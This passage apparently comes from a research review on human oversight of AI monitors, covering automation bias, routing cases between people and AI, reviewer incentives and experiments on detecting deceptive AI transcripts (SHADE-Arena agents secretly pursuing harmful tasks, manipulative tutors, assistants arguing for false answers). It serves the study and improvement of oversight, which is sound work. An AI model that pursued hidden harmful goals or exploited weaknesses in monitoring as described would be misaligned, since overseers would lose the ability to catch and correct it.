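The average combined gains in some cases with losses in others. Seeing the AI's prediction helped when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and hurt when the AI was uncertain. Seeing the prediction also helped radiologists who were unsure and hurt those who were already confident that the condition was absent. An ideal reasoner who knew how reliable the AI was would never do worse on average with the extra information, since they could ignore it.

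To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues modelled how radiologists combined the two judgements. They used odds, which are the probability that the condition is present divided by the probability that it is absent:

log(final odds) = b × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + d × log(radiologist's own odds).

The strength of the AI's evidence is the factor by which its prediction should multiply the odds. For an ideal reasoner, this factor includes only what the AI adds to what the radiologist already knows, and the weights on the AI's evidence (b) and the radiologist's own judgement (d) are both 1. The estimates were 0.26 for b and 0.88 for d, so the radiologists heavily underweighted the AI compared with their own judgement.

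The radiologists also showed correlation neglect. In the model that best fitted their decisions, they treated the AI's prediction as evidence independent of their own judgement, although both came partly from the same X-ray.

This can push a judgement in the wrong direction, as an invented example shows. Suppose 10% of patients have a condition. A radiologist sees a shadow on an X-ray and estimates a 40% chance that this patient has it, while the AI gives 30%. Since 30% is three times the usual rate, the AI's prediction looks like evidence for the condition, and taken alone it would multiply the odds by about 3.9. But the AI's prediction is also based on the shadow. If the AI usually gives probabilities higher than 30% to patients who have both the shadow and the condition, its 30% here is weak evidence against the condition. If that evidence should multiply the radiologist's odds by 0.7,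 the correct estimate is about 32%.

A radiologist who counted the AI's answer as fully independent evidence would instead estimate 72%. With the weights from the experiment, the estimate is about 50%. Underweighting the AI therefore reduces the error from counting the shadow twice, but the radiologist is still further from the correct estimate than before they saw the AI's answer.

The researchers calculated that correlation neglect pointed radiologists in the wrong direction in 22.5% of their assessments. In those cases, seeing the AI's prediction increased their average error by 4.2 percentage points. In another 25.1%, it pointed them in the right direction without overshooting, and their error fell by 9.5 points. In the rest, the direction was right but it could overshoot, and their error rose by 3.2 points. Across all assessments, these effects almost cancel out.

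Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist alone, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes. For one of the two main conditions, the best policy would involve a radiologist in 51% of cases if missing the condition was serious enough. In most of those cases, the radiologist would not see the AI's prediction.

The conclusion may not apply to newer systems. The AI was an image classifier from 2019 that gave only probabilities, and the researchers say that generative AI may lead to different results. They measured accuracy against expert opinion because most of these conditions have no definitive test.

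### Relying on an AI too little and too much

The same reviewer can both under-use and over-use the monitor, because the two errors occur in different cases. The hypothetical reviewer who adopts the monitor's verdict in four out of five disagreements rejects it in 6 of the 30 cases where it is right, which is under-use, and accepts it in 4 of the 5 cases where it is wrong, which is over-use. Making the reviewer more or less trusting in general would reduce one error but increase the other.

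Skitka's students similarly estimated that the aid's prompts were correct about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, yet they followed most of the wrong ones. Their low trust in the aid overall did not reliably lead them to check individual prompts.

The studies also use different standards. The flight and mammography experiments measure how often people follow wrong advice, while the radiology model compares the weight people give to advice with the weight it deserves. Following wrong advice can be reasonable. If an AI is right 95% of the time and a reviewer has only a weak reason to doubt it, accepting its answer is sensible even when it turns out to be wrong. This doesn't excuse the errors of Skitka's students, who knew the gauges were always right, but the mammogram readers had no infallible source to check.

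People can also underuse an AI for different reasons. Alex Moehring, who worked on both the radiology and fact-checking experiments described earlier, compares them in an interview (Krass, 2025, *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings*). Unlike the overconfident fact-checkers, the radiologists assessed their own information fairly accurately but underestimated the AI. Telling people how accurate the AI is might therefore help radiologists more than fact-checkers, who may first need feedback on their own errors.

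### Answering before seeing the AI

One remedy is to make reviewers commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this and two other designs with 199 people who had to replace an ingredient in meals to lower the carbohydrates. Some participants answered first and could revise after seeing the AI's suggestion. Others had to wait for the suggestion or click to request it. Together, the three designs reduced how often people followed wrong suggestions, compared with showing a suggestion and an explanation immediately, but people still followed some. Participants liked the most effective designs least, and people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others.

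Answering before seeing the AI's recommendation may not protect a reviewer's final decision much. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports an experiment in which Pesapane and colleagues planted wrong AI recommendations. When radiologists saw the recommendation first, they followed it in 65 of 180 readings (36.1%). When they answered first, they switched from a correct answer to the AI's wrong one in 61 of 180 (33.9%). These rates measure slightly different things, but they provide little evidence that reaching the right answer first made radiologists much harder to mislead.

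The reviewer's first answer is still useful if the team records it. A formula can combine this independent judgement with the monitor's, and the developer can use it to measure the opportunity and error correlation even if the reviewer later changes their mind. But reviewers have to read each case without help first, so the AI can't save them time at that stage.

### Explanations

In an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, participants judged whether reviews were positive or negative and answered questions from a law school admission test, with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. The human-AI teams did better than either member alone. Adding explanations of the AI's answers, which are meant to help people recognise when the AI is wrong, didn't increase the gain. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

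Pesapane and colleagues found the opposite with heatmaps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced the AI. According to AuntMinnieEurope, radiologists followed wrong recommendations less often when heatmaps were added. The rate fell from 36.1% to 17.8% when they saw the AI's answer before giving their own, and from 33.9% to 17.2% when they answered first.

The difference may be due to how easily people could check the explanations. A radiologist can look at a highlighted area and see that it contains nothing suspicious, but an argument for a wrong answer to a logic question may sound convincing until the reader has worked through the whole question. For transcripts, a monitor that points to the exact command it flagged as harmful may therefore help more than one that gives a general reason. A "harmless" verdict would be harder to explain this way, because there may be no single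 step to point to. A developer could also show reviewers only the relevant evidence and withhold the verdict, so that they have no answer to copy.

### Showing the AI's answer selectively

A developer can also show the AI's answer only where it is likely to help. Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I Stay or Should I Show?*, define the value of showing it on a case x as

V(x) = r₀(x) − r₁(x),

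where r₀ is the probability that a typical person makes an error without the AI's answer and r₁ is the probability with it. If V is negative, the answer does more harm than good. The best policy shows it only where V is positive, starting with the highest values if there is a limit on how many answers it can show. Unlike routing, this leaves every decision to a person.

One person can't judge the same case for the first time both with and without advice, so Giacchetta and colleagues estimated V from different people who had judged the same cases under the two conditions. When people had to tell legitimate emails from fraudulent ones, they were about 79% accurate if they never saw the AI's answer and 76% if they always did. Selective disclosure, limited to 30% of emails, reached about 81%. On the distorted pictures from Steyvers and colleagues' study, where advice usually helped, accuracy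 was about 77% without advice, 85% with it and 86% with selective disclosure.

Showing advice on the most uncertain cases worked less well. On the emails, it never did better than showing no advice. The AI's answer does not always help with cases that people find hard.

Those results came from decisions that people had already made. In two new experiments with 545 people, either the policy chose when to show advice or participants requested it. On the pictures, participants were 80% accurate with the policy and 77% when they chose for themselves. On the emails, the figures were 82% and 83%, which is not a detectable difference. People followed the advice on emails less often when they hadn't asked for it (85%, compared with 96%). If the AI's answer had been used as the final answer whenever the policy showed it, accuracy on the emails would have been 85%.

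Neither experiment included people who always or never saw advice, so the experiments don't show that selective disclosure works better in live use than those simpler options. Selective disclosure also needs many human decisions made with and without advice, and a developer might have to collect them again after replacing the monitor or the reviewers.

### Changing the AI's advice

Developers could also train an AI to focus on information people aren't already using, as Moehring suggested to Krass. Its advice would then overlap less with the reviewer's own evidence, so correlation neglect would do less harm. Such an AI might be less accurate on its own but more useful to a person.

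In the mammography study, readers were better at rejecting false alarms than at finding cancers the AI had missed, so the researchers recommend setting the AI's threshold to reduce misses, AuntMinnie reports. But readers also took longer on cases with more marks, spending a median of 34 seconds on those with four or more and 25 seconds on those with none.

### Training and the EU AI Act

In a second experiment, Skitka tested whether training, on-screen reminders or a second person could prevent automation bias. The 144 students worked alone or in pairs, again with six unprompted events and six wrong prompts. Telling them they must check the aid's prompts made no detectable difference, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to each prompt or giving them a partner. Students taught about automation bias followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong prompts, compared with 3.84 after ordinary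 training, but the teaching had no effect on how many unprompted events they missed.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, override their outputs and remain aware of automation bias. Skitka's results suggest that this awareness may help people reject wrong alerts but may not help them notice what a monitor has missed. The physicians' 20 hours of AI training didn't fully protect them from automation bias either.

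The Act originally applied these requirements to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest for systems in listed areas such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Providers should check the Act's current text for the date that applies to their system.

For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces, Article 14 also requires, with some exceptions, that at least two people separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. Skitka's pairs worked side by side, so their results don't show that separate checks would fail. But if both people see the AI's proposed match before they judge it, they may still make the same mistake.

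## Dividing scarce human attention and keeping reviewers working

Economists use two ideas that sound like complementarity, but neither implies that a team is more accurate than its better member. Comparative advantage concerns who should do which work when time is short. Inputs are complements in production when having more of one makes the other more valuable.

### Comparative advantage

Suppose an AI monitor can clear 10 deception cases or 20 code defects per hour, while a person can clear 6 deception cases or 2 code defects. For now, assume they are equally accurate. The monitor is faster at both tasks, but it could clear 2 code defects in the time it needs for one deception case. The person could clear only a third of a code defect in the time they need for one deception case, so the person has a comparative advantage in deception cases.

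Suppose the developer has 10 hours of monitor time a day and must clear 50 deception cases. Working alone, the monitor clears those cases in 5 hours and 100 code defects in the other 5. A person who spends 5 hours on code defects clears only 10 more. If they spend those hours on deception instead, they clear 30 cases, and the monitor needs only 2 hours for the other 20. It can clear 160 code defects in its remaining 8 hours.

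This argument depends on monitor time being scarce. An hour of the person's work on deception saves 0.6 hours of monitor time, which is worth $3 if monitor time costs $5 an hour. A developer who can cheaply run more copies of the monitor doesn't need a person for extra capacity, so the person is worth paying only to correct the monitor's errors.

That can reverse the assignment. Suppose the person corrects the monitor on a net 5% of deception cases and 20% of code cases, after subtracting the correct verdicts they wrongly overturn. They then remove 0.3 errors per hour on deception and 0.4 on code, so they should work on code unless an error about deception does at least a third more damage than an error about code.

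Handovers between people and AI can also change who should do each step. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, model work as a sequence of steps and show that assigning steps by comparative advantage can be a mistake when AI performs several in a row. For example, a person might be relatively good at the middle step of a review, but giving it to them would add two handovers, one to the person and one back to the AI.

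### Complements in production

People and an AI monitor can achieve complementarity even when improving the monitor makes the people less valuable. In the fact-checking predictions described earlier, routing uncertain statements to people helped both AIs, but it helped GPT-5.6 Sol much less than GPT-4o because the better AI left people fewer errors to correct. Economists would call people and AI accuracy substitutes in this case.

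Other improvements to a monitor can make the reviewer more valuable. If the monitor points to the suspicious command and the reviewer can check 12 transcripts an hour instead of 6, the reviewer finds twice as many errors per hour, provided the monitor's error rate stays the same.

More AI agents also mean more work to check. Buteau, in *when ai makes execution cheap verification captures the value*, summarises a theory in which AI lowers the cost of carrying out tasks much faster than the cost of checking them, so people's capacity to check becomes the scarce input. Cheaper agents would therefore raise the value of human review, while accurate monitors would lower it.

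### Paying people to find rare errors

Reviewers also need a reason to check carefully. Suppose a developer pays a bonus for each AI error that a reviewer catches. Let c be the cost of the reviewer's effort on one check, p the share of AI answers that are wrong, and d the share of errors that a check finds. A bonus of B makes checking worthwhile only if

B > c / (pd).

If checking an answer costs the reviewer $1 of effort and catches half of the errors, the bonus for each error caught must exceed $20 to make checking worthwhile when 10% of the AI's answers are wrong, and $200 when 1% are.

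The $200 bonus is worth paying if an error does more than $200 of damage. Finding an error takes more work when errors are rare, but the developer still pays about $1 per check, because the reviewer earns the bonus once in every 200 checks on average. However, the reviewer's income becomes less predictable. The chance of earning nothing from 100 careful checks rises from less than 1% to 61%, and many reviewers would want extra pay for taking that risk.

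Costs rise much further if the developer pays a bonus for each correct final answer, whether the AI or the reviewer got it right. A reviewer can then collect most of the bonuses by accepting every AI answer unread. If the AI is wrong 1% of the time, checking improves the chance of a correct answer by only half a percentage point, so the bonus must still exceed $200 to justify $1 of effort. The developer now pays that bonus on nearly every case, for an average of about $199 per case.

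Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, of the Wharton School, call this problem the human-AI contracting paradox. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* explains that a firm might respond by delaying a better AI, relying on the AI alone and accepting some failures, or choosing a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged. Any of these can be rational for the firm even when a person working with the better AI would produce the best results.

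Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove a more general version in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*. In their model, a reviewer chooses how much effort to put in, and more effort catches more errors, with diminishing returns. The employer can't observe the effort and pays according to which final answers are correct. If pay rises by a fixed amount per correct answer and reviewers are indifferent to risk, the expected payment needed to sustain a given effort grows at least in proportion to 1/p, where p is the AI's error rate. Under more complicated pay rules the payment must still grow, but the minimum they prove rises only with the logarithm of 1/p. When the AI's error rate falls from 10% to 1%, the first minimum increases tenfold and the second doubles.

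Spot checks don't keep reviewers working if the AI is as accurate on the checked cases as on the rest. Paying reviewers for agreeing with one another doesn't either, because they will agree if they all accept the AI's answers.

It helps if the AI's weaknesses are predictable. If the AI is wrong in 1% of cases but all its errors fall within a recognisable tenth of them, the error rate in that tenth is 10%. The bonus then falls back to $20, and the reviewer can ignore the other cases. In Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, Cachon says that knowing when to let the AI take a task is a separate skill from reviewing or fixing its output. Cachon also recommends making inspection easier. If better software cut the effort of a check from $1 to 25 cents, the $200 bonus would fall to $50.

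### Authority and less reliable AI

A reviewer may also work harder if their decision counts. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) models an organisation that chooses whether a person or an AI has the final say. The AI identifies the organisation's best option with a fixed probability. The person can find good options only through effort, and their preferred option differs somewhat from the organisation's. Whoever has authority uses the other's recommendation only if they have found no good option themselves.

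When the AI has authority, the person's work matters only if the AI finds nothing, so they put in less effort. Giving the person authority encourages them to work, but the organisation then has to accept their preferred option whenever they find it. The table applies the model to invented numbers. The best option is worth 100 to the organisation and the person's favourite is worth 90. The person gets half as much from the organisation's best option as from their own favourite. Their effort responds strongly to incentives, and without an AI they would always find their favourite.

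| How often the AI finds the best option | Average value if the AI has authority | Average value if the person has authority |
|---|---|---|
| Never (no AI) | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| 50% | 72.5 | 80.0 |
| 80% | 83.6 | 86.0 |
| 95% | 95.2 | 92.4 |

With the 50% AI, the person finds an option 75% of the time if they have authority and 50% if they don't. The organisation should therefore leave the person in charge, although it would do even better without this AI. The 95% AI is reliable enough to take over.

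Athey and colleagues distinguish four kinds of AI that an organisation might want. "Replacement" AI makes the decision and should be as good as possible. "Augmentation" AI should also be as good as possible, but the person decides. "Unreliable" AI makes the decision but is deliberately worse than it could be, so that people keep working. "Antagonistic" AI leaves the decision to the person but leans towards options they dislike, so that they work harder to avoid relying on it. The last two make sense only if people's effort responds strongly to the AI's quality.

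The model fits safety oversight imperfectly. In the model, the organisation takes no action and loses nothing if neither the person nor the AI finds a good option. In safety oversight, harm may happen if the monitor and the reviewer both miss a harmful transcript, so a deliberately unreliable monitor is far more dangerous than it is in the model.

### Recruiters with better and worse AI

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested whether people work harder with a worse AI. In the experiment, 181 professional recruiters decided which of 44 job applicants had enough mathematical ability to interview. The applications came from an international survey that had measured people's mathematical skills, so the correct answers were known. Recruiters earned their usual hourly rate plus up to $20 for accuracy. They worked with no AI, an AI that was about 75% or 85% accurate, or perfect predictions.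 Those with an AI knew roughly how accurate it was.

The table leaves out the recruiters with perfect predictions and 19 recruiters who failed an attention check. It covers the last 32 applications, which followed a practice period with feedback.

| AI | Recruiters' accuracy | Time per application |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | 20 seconds |
| 75% accurate | 75.4% | 30 seconds |
| 85% accurate | 74.4% | 19 seconds |

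The difference in time between the two AI groups was clear, but the one-point difference in accuracy could easily be chance. Recruiters with the worse AI did better on a 10-point measure that combined their decisions with their confidence, though this result was borderline. The groups did not differ detectably in how often recruiters clicked to see more of an application.

These results only partly support the idea that good AI makes people lazy. Recruiters with the 85% AI spent about as long on each application as those with no AI, while the 75% AI made recruiters take 50% longer. Recruiters with the 75% AI also appear to have followed its advice only 53% of the time, compared with 74% for the better AI. But the 53% is hard to reconcile with their accuracy of 75.4%. To be that accurate while rejecting 47% of the advice, they would have had to reject about 95% of the AI's wrong recommendations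 and only 31% of its right ones, which would be remarkable for people who were 72% accurate alone.

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, notes that the 85% AI alone would have been about 11 points more accurate than the recruiters using it. A worse AI might have kept the recruiters alert, but letting the better one decide would have helped far more. Collins also notes that the two groups read different descriptions of their AI as well as different accuracy figures. For example, one group read that the better AI had made "a few mistakes", and the other read that the worse AI had made "some mistakes", so the wording may have influenced how hard people worked. Collins thinks the effect on time is more likely to replicate than the effect on accuracy.

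### Planted test cases

A developer can keep errors common enough to be worth looking for, without making the AI worse on real cases, by adding test cases in which the AI's answer is known to be wrong. The reviewer earns a bonus for catching either a planted error or a real one. If planted and real errors together make up 6% of cases, the bonus needed in the earlier example falls from $200 to about $33, and the chance of earning nothing from 100 checks falls from 61% to about 5%. With planted errors in 5% of cases, a bonus of just over $40 would make checking worthwhile even if the AI never made a real error.

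With a 1% error rate, a reviewer who is given planted cases still has to check about 200 real cases for each real error they catch, plus about 10 planted cases. But planted cases make the reviewer's pay more predictable, and the developer knows the answers to them without an investigation. They may also help reviewers miss fewer rare targets, if reviewers miss them partly because they seldom see any.

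Yin and colleagues propose a version called sentinel auditing, which pays the bonus only on planted cases. The employer makes the AI give a wrong answer on a randomly chosen share of cases, ρ, and pays b whenever the reviewer answers one of them correctly. In their simplest example, effort runs from 0 to 1 and equals the share of errors the reviewer catches. Its cost is half its square, so the reviewer chooses

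effort = ρb.

With 5% planted cases and a $10 bonus, the reviewer catches half of the errors and earns an average of 25 cents per case. This incentive doesn't depend on the AI's real error rate, so the reviewer has the same reason to work however accurate the AI becomes. If the employer instead paid for every correct answer, getting the same effort would cost about $50 per case when the AI was wrong 1% of the time.

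Planted cases also use up time that reviewers could spend on real ones. Yin and colleagues calculate the best share of planted cases for an employer who uses reviewers' answers to estimate an average, such as how often a model misbehaves. With fixed pay of $1 per case, a $10 bonus and no cost for creating the planted cases, their formula gives about 9%. In simulations with survey and protein data, their full method cost roughly 70–80% less than the alternatives for equally precise estimates. But the simulated reviewers followed the effort formula exactly.

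Real reviewers might find ways around the scheme. The model assumes that a given amount of effort catches planted and real errors equally often. If the planted errors are easier to spot, reviewers can earn the bonus by skimming. The model also assumes that reviewers never change a correct answer. When the only verdicts are harmful and harmless, a reviewer could catch every error by reversing every AI verdict without reading the transcript. With errors in 6% of cases and a $33 bonus, this would earn about $2 per case. The developer would have to deduct slightly more than that for each wrong reversal to make this unprofitable.

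### Gathering less information after AI advice

Reviewers often have to look for more evidence, for example by opening logs or phoning a supplier. Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, model a person who sees an AI's advice, decides how much more information to gather, and then acts. The person interprets the advice correctly and weighs the benefit of more information against the effort of gathering it, which depends on how much uncertainty the information removes. Chen and colleagues measure the quality of the final decision without subtracting that effort, as an employer might if the reviewer bears it.

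They prove that advice never lowers the average quality of decisions when there are only two possible states of the world, but that it can when there are three. In their example, 10% of patients have a severe condition, 30% are low-risk, and 60% have a condition that makes treatment harmful. Treatment is worth 3 for severe patients, 1 for low-risk patients and −3 for the rest, and not treating is worth 0. Without AI, the doctor finds it worth investigating before deciding, and the average value of the decision is 0.364.

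Now an AI identifies every severe patient perfectly. The doctor treats those patients, which contributes 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 to the average value. Among the others, the possible benefit of treating low-risk patients is too small to justify an investigation, so the doctor treats none of them. The average value falls to 0.3, a loss of 17.6%. The doctor is still better off because the AI has spared them an investigation with a burden equivalent to 0.244.

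Something similar could happen in oversight. If a monitor reliably detects stolen payments, a reviewer might stop opening the transcripts it passes and miss leaked customer data they would have found there. The result for two states is reassuring only if every harmful transcript is equally serious and equally hard to investigate. Chen and colleagues also show that whenever harmful advice is possible, making the advice more informative can make decisions worse before it makes them better.

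However, the losses may be small. In another example from Chen and colleagues, a person sorts cases into three important categories and one routine category. Advice draws attention towards the routine category but lowers the average value of the decisions by only about 0.6%. These examples are calculated, and Chen and colleagues call for studies that measure how AI advice changes what people investigate. The fact-checking experiment described earlier offers some evidence, since participants made less effort when the AI was confident. A developer could collect more by logging which files reviewers open with and without the monitor's verdict.

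The experiments with recruiters and fact-checkers were also too short to show what happens to reviewers who do little checking for months. IORA (2026), a research institute at the National University of Singapore, announced a talk by Robert Shumsky on a model in which checking AI output also preserves workers' expertise. If that is right, a check that finds nothing may still be worthwhile because it keeps the reviewer able to catch a later error. In the discussion with Cachon reported by Wharton, host Prasanna Tambe suggested periodically taking the AI away so that people keep their skills. A developer could use those periods to measure how accurate reviewers still are without it.

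## Experiments that combine people and AI on oversight tasks

Few of the experiments described so far involved people checking the work of AI systems, but three linked studies did or came close. Rishub Jain co-led the first and led the other two. In the first, people improved on an AI monitor that was more accurate than they were. The other two covered a wider range of tasks and found little or no improvement.

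### Fact-checking a chatbot

Jain and colleagues took 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot, now called Gemini, gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the majority label served as the right answer.

The AI monitor was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that had learned from demonstrations by human fact-checkers. For each sentence, it listed the factual claims, searched the web, selected quotations as evidence, explained what they implied for each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence, discarded badly formatted results and took the most common verdict. Its confidence was the share of the remaining runs that gave this verdict.

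The reviewers were 475 people from Prolific, a website that supplies paid research participants. They weren't fact-checking specialists. They could search the web but had no help from the monitor. Individually, they were right 75.1% of the time. A majority vote among the five or six people who judged each sentence was right 80.6% of the time, compared with 87.7% for the monitor.

The monitor's confidence was 62% or lower on 280 of the 1,918 sentences. On these, the monitor was right 60.5% of the time, while the reviewers' majority vote was right 71.3% of the time. Letting the reviewers decide these sentences produced about 30 more correct verdicts. That is 1.6% of all the sentences, which accounts for the entire gain in accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%. The monitor decided the other 1,638 sentences and was right on about 92% of them.

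The researchers chose the 62% threshold because it gave one of the best results on these same sentences, so 89.3% is probably a little too high. But a range of thresholds below 74% also beat the monitor alone, so the gain didn't depend on that exact number. The 62% threshold worked again when the researchers later collected new human answers, though this was only a partial check because the sentences and the monitor's verdicts were the same.

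### Showing evidence without a verdict

The researchers then tested whether the monitor could help people with the sentences it was unsure about. They compared nine forms of assistance with no assistance, using a separate group of about 72 people for each. The table shows how often individual reviewers were right on the 280 sentences.

| What reviewers saw | When the monitor was right | When the monitor was wrong | Overall |
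|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The 45% follows from the other figures in its row. Seeing the monitor's reasoning and verdicts helped people when the monitor was right and hurt them about as much when it was wrong, so the overall change could easily be due to chance. Seeing only the evidence helped people when the monitor was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong.

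Jain and colleagues suggest that the quotations may be useful, and even correct, even when the monitor draws the wrong conclusion from them, so a reviewer who sees only the quotations can draw a better one. Search results without selected quotations made no detectable difference. Neither did a "debate", in which reviewers saw two AI outputs arguing for opposite verdicts. Reviewers may have ignored the debate because it contained twice as much text as any other form of assistance.

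The harm from showing verdicts with reasoning is well supported, because it recurred in a second experiment that paid reviewers a bonus if at least 80% of their answers were correct. The benefit of evidence alone is less certain. Evidence alone was the only one of nine forms with a detectable overall benefit, and with that many comparisons, one form could appear beneficial by chance. In the bonus experiment, accuracy was 72.4% with evidence and 68.9% without it, a difference that could also be due to chance.

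### The effect of practice

The study's best result, 91.3%, came from routing the uncertain sentences to people who saw the evidence. The researchers collected enough answers to take majority votes, which were right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, about 67 more than the monitor got right.

Practice may explain much of the improvement from 89.3% to 91.3%. The people whose judgments went into the 89.3% figure were new to the task, while the evidence-assisted group was open to anyone from the earlier rounds. Individually, the assisted reviewers were right on 75.1% of the uncertain sentences, and in a later round, people from the same pool were right on 74.1% without assistance.

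Routing in that later round reached 90.3% with unassisted people and 90.5% with people who saw evidence, so evidence no longer made a detectable difference. The majority votes in this round combined fewer answers per sentence than the earlier ones, so the totals aren't strictly comparable. Showing people the monitor's verdicts, reasoning and confidence reduced their individual accuracy on the uncertain sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%.

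Practice may explain the improvement, but the study compared rounds rather than following individuals over time, so better reviewers may instead have been more likely to return. On all 1,918 sentences, individual accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.7%. Majority-vote accuracy reached 85.8% in the later round, but the size of that gain is unclear because the paper gives two first-round figures, 80.6% in the main text and 84.7% in an appendix.

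### Testing a wider range of tasks

Xu and colleagues tested whether the gain would extend to other tasks. They collected 1,886 items from nine sources, including graduate-level science questions, logic puzzles, long stories and facts that take several searches to find. Three of the sources contained transcripts, and reviewers had to say whether an AI assistant was behaving suspiciously:

- In Hidden Agenda, a tutor may be trying to get the user to do something else, such as click a suspicious link.
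- In SHADE-Arena, an agent does an office task and may also be pursuing a harmful one in secret.
- In Web of Lies, an assistant may be arguing for a false answer.

GPT-5-mini answered each item 20 times and stated its confidence. The human answers came from 420 people on Prolific, with at least three for each item. They were lay reviewers, so the results may not apply to experts. They could use the web and other AI tools as long as they didn't rely entirely on AI, so some "unassisted" answers may include help from AI, which would tend to make people's errors more like the model's.

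The researchers left out one source on which the model was 98% accurate. They used 40% of the remaining items to calibrate confidence and set thresholds, and tested the results on the other 952.

| | People right | People wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini right | 390 | 266 | 656 |
| GPT-5-mini wrong | 85 | 211 | 296 |
| Total | 475 | 477 | 952 |

The model was right on 68.9% of the items, and people's majority vote was right on 49.9%. The majority vote was right and the model wrong on 8.9% of the items, so perfect routing between them would have reached 77.8%. The best routing rules reached 69.3%, about four more correct answers than the model alone.

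Routing achieved so little because it sent people only 9 of the 85 items that they got right and the model got wrong. On the other 76, the model's average confidence was 70% even after calibration. Even a threshold chosen using the test answers would have reached only 69.5%.

Four answers are too few to show a real gain. If the true gain were 0.4 percentage points, a study this size would detect it about 5.4% of the time, barely more often than it would report a difference if there were none. The researchers calculated that they needed 1,500 items to detect a gain like the one in Jain and colleagues, but they could test routing on only 952. The study therefore can't rule out a somewhat larger gain either.

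### Confidence and opportunity on deception transcripts

GPT-5-mini's confidence did not indicate when it was wrong about deception. The confidence had an AUROC of about 0.5 across the 306 transcripts, the same as chance, and none of the 39 ways of calculating or recalibrating it was useful. Yet the deception transcripts seemed to offer the most room for improvement. On SHADE-Arena, only the people were right on 21.9% of the test transcripts, but routing brought no improvement.

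The labels may be part of the problem. Xu and colleagues labelled a SHADE-Arena transcript deceptive if the agent completed the harmful task and not deceptive if it didn't, so a judge who spotted a failed attempt would be marked wrong. Shi and colleagues, who also used SHADE-Arena, found a transcript in which the model correctly described a data leak but its verdict was scored as an error against the label. By these labels, GPT-5-mini was right on 59% of the 106 transcripts, while calling every transcript suspicious would have been right on 67%.

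Opportunity can also come from lucky guesses. When there are only two possible answers, a reviewer who tosses a coin is right on half of the model's errors. On the SHADE-Arena test transcripts, the model was wrong 42% of the time and people were right 42% of the time, so opportunity would have been about 18% even if human and model errors were unrelated. Much of the measured 21.9% could therefore be luck, which no routing rule can predict.

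### Where people and the model did better

Xu and colleagues read the items on which people and the model disagreed and found different strengths.

| Task | People did better on | GPT-5-mini did better on |
|---|---|---|
| Fact questions | Facts that a single search can find | Questions that combine several facts |
| Hidden Agenda | Social manipulation, such as coaxing out a researcher's email address | Technical threats, such as suspicious links |
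| SHADE-Arena | Signs of everyday fraud | Small departures from the instructions, such as paying a wrong amount |

These patterns rest on few cases. On the test items, people alone were right on 7 Hidden Agenda transcripts and 14 from SHADE-Arena.

Shi and colleagues later tested whether such patterns could guide routing on new tasks. They described the patterns to GPT-5.4-mini and had it decide from each question alone whether a person or the AI should answer. Averaged over eight datasets, this routing scored 1.1 points below using the AI for everything, a difference that could be due to chance. Routing did better than the AI alone at judging whether an assistant's message was deceptive, but worse on questions about culture.

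### Two suggested answers, or a list of subtasks

Xu and colleagues also tried two forms of assistance on items where the model was least confident, 122 of which were in the test set.

In top-2 assistance, reviewers saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Their individual accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's 37.7%. By majority vote, the assisted reviewers got 47 items right, and the model got 46.

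Most of the improvement came from items the model got right, where people's accuracy rose from 43.5% to 60.9%. On items the model got wrong, their accuracy rose from 19.3% to 24.6%, which could be chance. The researchers call this pattern over-reliance, and reviewers adopted the model's wrong suggestions 61% of the time. But accuracy on those items did not fall, so this is weaker evidence of harm than Jain and colleagues found for verdicts with reasoning.

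In subtask delegation, GPT-5-mini divided each question into an average of nine smaller ones, answered them, asked people about those where its confidence was below 80%, and combined everything into a final answer. This raised majority-vote accuracy from 45% to 55% on questions that combine several facts, although there were only 20 of them. On 16 questions about long stories, accuracy rose from 37.5% to 62.5%, but people answered almost none of the subtasks for the long-story questions, and accuracy only matched that of the model working alone.

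The final answer was wrong on all 17 deception transcripts. The model had divided the topic of the conversation into subtasks, instead of the question about the assistant's behaviour. When a tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link during a chat about gardening, the subtasks were about weeds, plants and cats. Guessing would have been right about half the time, so the final answers probably didn't address the question.

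The paper gives conflicting accounts of whether reviewers saw the model's answers to the subtasks. It says in the results section that they didn't, and uses this to explain why delegation caused less over-reliance. But according to the methods section and the appendix's description of the interface, each subtask appeared with the AI's proposed answer. The interface description is more detailed, so reviewers probably did see the answers, which makes the explanation doubtful.

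### A larger test on safety tasks

Shi and colleagues assembled 3,957 items from eight datasets. Most involve a judgement that an overseer of AI might have to make.

| Dataset | Items | What the judge decides |
|---|---|---|
| CulturalBench | 1,227 | Which statements about a culture are true |
| AttuneBench | 800 | Which of two AI replies a user preferred |
| SafeAgentBench | 640 | Whether a household robot should carry out a task |
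| Liars' Bench | 464 | Whether an AI's message is deceptive |
| BBEH-Safety | 300 | Answers to difficult reasoning questions |
| FACTS Search | 300 | Answers to questions that need web searches |
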